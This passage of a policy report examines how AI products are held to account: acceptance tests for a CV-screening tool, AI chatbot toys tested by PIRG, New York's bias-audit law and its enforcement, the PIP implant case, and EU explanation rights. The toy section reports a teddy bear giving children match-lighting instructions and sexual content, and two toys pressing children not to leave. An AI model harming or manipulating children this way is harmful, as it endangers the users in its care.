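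The contract would need a decision rule for that test. Suppose the sample contains 100 suitable applicants. If the tool finds only 70, the provider has almost certainly broken its promise, because a tool that met the guarantee would find 70 or fewer only about 1% of the time. But it would find 76 or fewer about one time in five, so the two sides could reasonably disagree about a result of 76 unless they had agreed on a rule beforehand.

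A large employer may be able to negotiate such terms, but a small one may have to accept the provider's standard contract. Consumers can rarely negotiate.

### AI toys

In 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested four toys that talk to children through AI chatbots and were sold for ages 3 to 12. Data Privacy and Security Insider lists them as Curio's Grok (a stuffed rocket), FoloToy's Kumma (a teddy bear), and two robots, Miko 3 and Robot MINI.

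The AI teddy bear Kumma "gave detailed instructions on how to light a match" and discussed sexually explicit topics in conversations lasting more than ten minutes (Combs, 2025). It also told testers where to find knives and pills, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *When an AI Teddy Bear Crosses the Line*. When testers said they had to go, two of the toys in PIRG's report sometimes discouraged them from leaving (quoted in FlowingData, 2025).

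US law already required independent laboratories to test toys. The federal toy standard, based on ASTM F963, covers hazards such as small parts, sharp edges, toxic metals, fire and batteries. It has no test for what a toy says, so a talking bear could pass every test and still explain how to light a match. US privacy law restricts the collection of personal data from children under 13, but it doesn't cover what a toy tells them.

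Parents would not have learned much more from the CE mark on a toy sold in Europe. The EU's 2009 toy safety rules also concentrate on physical, chemical and electrical hazards. A new regulation, which applies from August 2030, extends the safety assessment to children's mental health. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI that exploits children's vulnerability in ways likely to cause significant harm. That ban might cover the worst conversations, but it doesn't provide a test method for laboratories to use before the toy goes on sale.

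OpenAI suspended FoloToy, a developer using its technology, for violating its policies, OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) reports. FoloToy stopped selling all its AI toys for a time, according to the U.S. PIRG Education Fund. It then changed its Kumma bear after an internal safety audit. By December the bear was on sale again, and PIRG found that it no longer taught children to light matches or talked about sexual kinks, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.

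So a charity's tests and a supplier's terms of use led to the correction of a fault that the compulsory safety tests did not cover. This worked quickly, but it depended on PIRG choosing that bear and journalists reporting the result. A toy standard could require similar tests before sale. The tests would have to include long conversations, because single questions might miss faults that appear after ten minutes. The manufacturer would also need to repeat the tests when it changed the model, which it can do without physically changing the toy.

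### New York's law on hiring tools

Unlike a parent buying a toy, a job applicant has no say in which hiring tool the employer uses. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which took effect in July 2023, is meant to give applicants more information. It was the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial AI systems.

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the city's law on automated employment decision tools. An employer must obtain a bias audit within the year before it uses such a tool and must notify candidates, as DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) explains. An independent auditor must do the audit, and the employer must publish a summary of it on its website.

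The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio. To calculate it, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often. Suppose that 1,200 of the 2,000 people whose CVs the original tool screened were men and 800 were women:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,200 | 800 |
| Marked suitable | 108 | 52 |
| Selection rate | 9% | 6.5% |
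| Impact ratio | 9 / 9 = 1 | 6.5 / 9 = 0.72 |

The auditor must also calculate ratios for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Black women.

US regulators have long used the "four-fifths rule", which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. It is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 doesn't include it or any other pass mark. An employer could publish the ratio of 0.72 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though a rejected woman might be able to sue under another law.

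The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks people who can do the job. A tool that chose applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1. Even a tool with a ratio of 1 can be much worse at picking suitable people from one group. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 100 in each group are suitable. The tool selects 90 men, of whom 60 are suitable, and 90 women, of whom 30 are. Its ratio is 1, but it has missed 40 of the suitable men and 70 of the suitable women.

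### What employers published

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students look for audits and notices as if they were applying for jobs. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and job-site profiles. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice.

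The other employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Two employers could use the same software, and only the one that gave its scores more weight than any other factor would need an audit. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

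The published reports looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8, but employers may be publishing mainly the favourable ones. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is about $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, so a lawyer might advise an employer to keep a bad result private.

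*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a larger review, covered all 116 audits that the researchers could find up to early November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. The reports in the earlier study contained about 30 ratios each, so a small share of low ratios can affect a large share of audits. The two findings therefore conflict less than they seem to.

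Gerchick and colleagues found several reasons to distrust even the good results:

- **Missing data.** In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 45 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.9. If it also rejected 20 applicants of unknown sex, and all of them were women, the true rate for women would be 45 out of 120, or 37.5%, and the ratio would be 0.75. On this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the figure would be 28%.
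- **The wrong cut-off.** For tools that give scores, auditors compare how many people in each group score above the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do so, giving a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 people, and 15 of them are men, the ratio for those interviews is 0.33.
- **Other people's data.** Auditors can pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an audit may contain little or no information about the employer that publishes it. Some audits used artificial test data, and one auditor had produced the scores with a random number generator.

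One auditor declared that tools had "passed", even when it didn't know the race or sex of most applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two auditors could therefore both follow the rules when examining the same tool and still publish different ratios.

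### Enforcement in New York

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how DCWP enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The Comptroller's staff made test complaints by telephone, and most never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. DCWP had checked 32 companies and found few problems, but the Comptroller found 17 potential violations among the same companies. Timko and Schmidt report these details in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which carries out such bias audits and could gain from stricter enforcement.

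DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised clearer instructions for complaints and better reviews of audits. But it would not commit to studying why so few people complain, looking for unreported violations, or fully investigating the violations the Comptroller had found. Applicants often don't know that a tool rejected them, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance.

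The department has since become more active. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that it has a new commissioner (Sam Levine), a bigger budget, more staff and a research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decisions are one of its priorities. Levine has emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). Much of the new work concerns prices and subscriptions, so it isn't clear how much attention hiring tools will get.

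A pass mark alone would not fix the law, because employers could still decide that the law didn't apply to them. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to submit every audit to the enforcement agency for a central public register. That would make missing and replaced reports easier to notice, particularly if employers also had to register the tools they considered exempt.

### The PIP implants and the duty of an assessor

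When a manufacturer can't pay, the people it harmed may sue the body that approved its product. Women with breast implants from the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) did this. PIP had filled many implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel in its approved design. French inspectors discovered this in 2010, and the company went bankrupt. A French court later convicted its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud.

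The German company TÜV Rheinland was PIP's notified body. It examined the implant's design documents and PIP's quality management system, and visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit in advance, did not have the implants tested, and never looked at PIP's business records. A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP wasn't using the approved gel.

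The EU's Court of Justice ruled on her case in February 2017. It held that notified bodies have no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records. But a notified body that has evidence of a possible fault must take all necessary steps to find out whether the device conforms. The court accepted that the assessment is meant to protect patients, but held that national law determines when they can claim compensation.

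National courts then reached different results, so a patient's chance of compensation from the assessor depended partly on where she sued. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because TÜV Rheinland had received no such warning. In a separate case in 2020, the same court accepted that a notified body can be liable to patients if it neglects its duties, and sent the case back to a lower court. In May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

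The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices made the checks stricter by requiring notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples. The AI Act allows notified bodies to run extra tests during their periodic audits but does not require unannounced visits. An AI company could copy PIP's fraud by giving the assessor a better model than the one it sells. The assessor could check for this by buying access under another name and comparing the two models' answers.

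A rejected job applicant would have no notified body to sue, because makers of hiring tools assess their own systems.

### Rights to an explanation and to complain

Affected people in the EU have some rights that don't depend on whether an AI system conforms to requirements. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. When the law allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to review it.

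Companies can't always avoid the rules on automated decisions by having an employee approve the computer's output. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. An employer that interviews only the people its CV tool marks as suitable may therefore be covered, even if a recruiter sends the rejections.

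The person can also ask how the decision was made. In one case, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. One way to explain a result is to say how different data would have changed it. For example, the CV tool's report might show that the applicant would have got an interview with six more months of warehouse work.

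Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation for most high-risk uses in Annex III, even when a person makes the final decision. The deployer must explain the role the AI system played and the main elements of the decision. Because the right depends on the high-risk category, it may have little practical use until the rules for that category apply in December 2027. From then on, deployers will also have to tell people when they use such a system to make decisions about them.

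An explanation of one decision doesn't show how often the system is wrong. An applicant might learn that the system gave them a low mark for written language, but not that it misses half of the suitable applicants who write in a second language.

Anyone who suspects a breach of the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, but the Act doesn't entitle them to compensation. The GDPR entitles people to compensation for harm caused by a breach of its rules, and also allows them to complain to a data protection authority or go to court.

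EU discrimination law may offer applicants a stronger claim. Once they show facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none. A published impact ratio could be one of those facts, but the EU has no equivalent of Local Law 144, and applicants usually know only about their own rejection.

Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as national equality bodies, may be able to fill this gap. Under Article 77 of the AI Act, they can obtain the documentation for a high-risk system, and if it isn't enough, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test. An equality body could ask for the CV tool to be tested on several hundred CVs from suitable people who write in a second language, which no single applicant could arrange.
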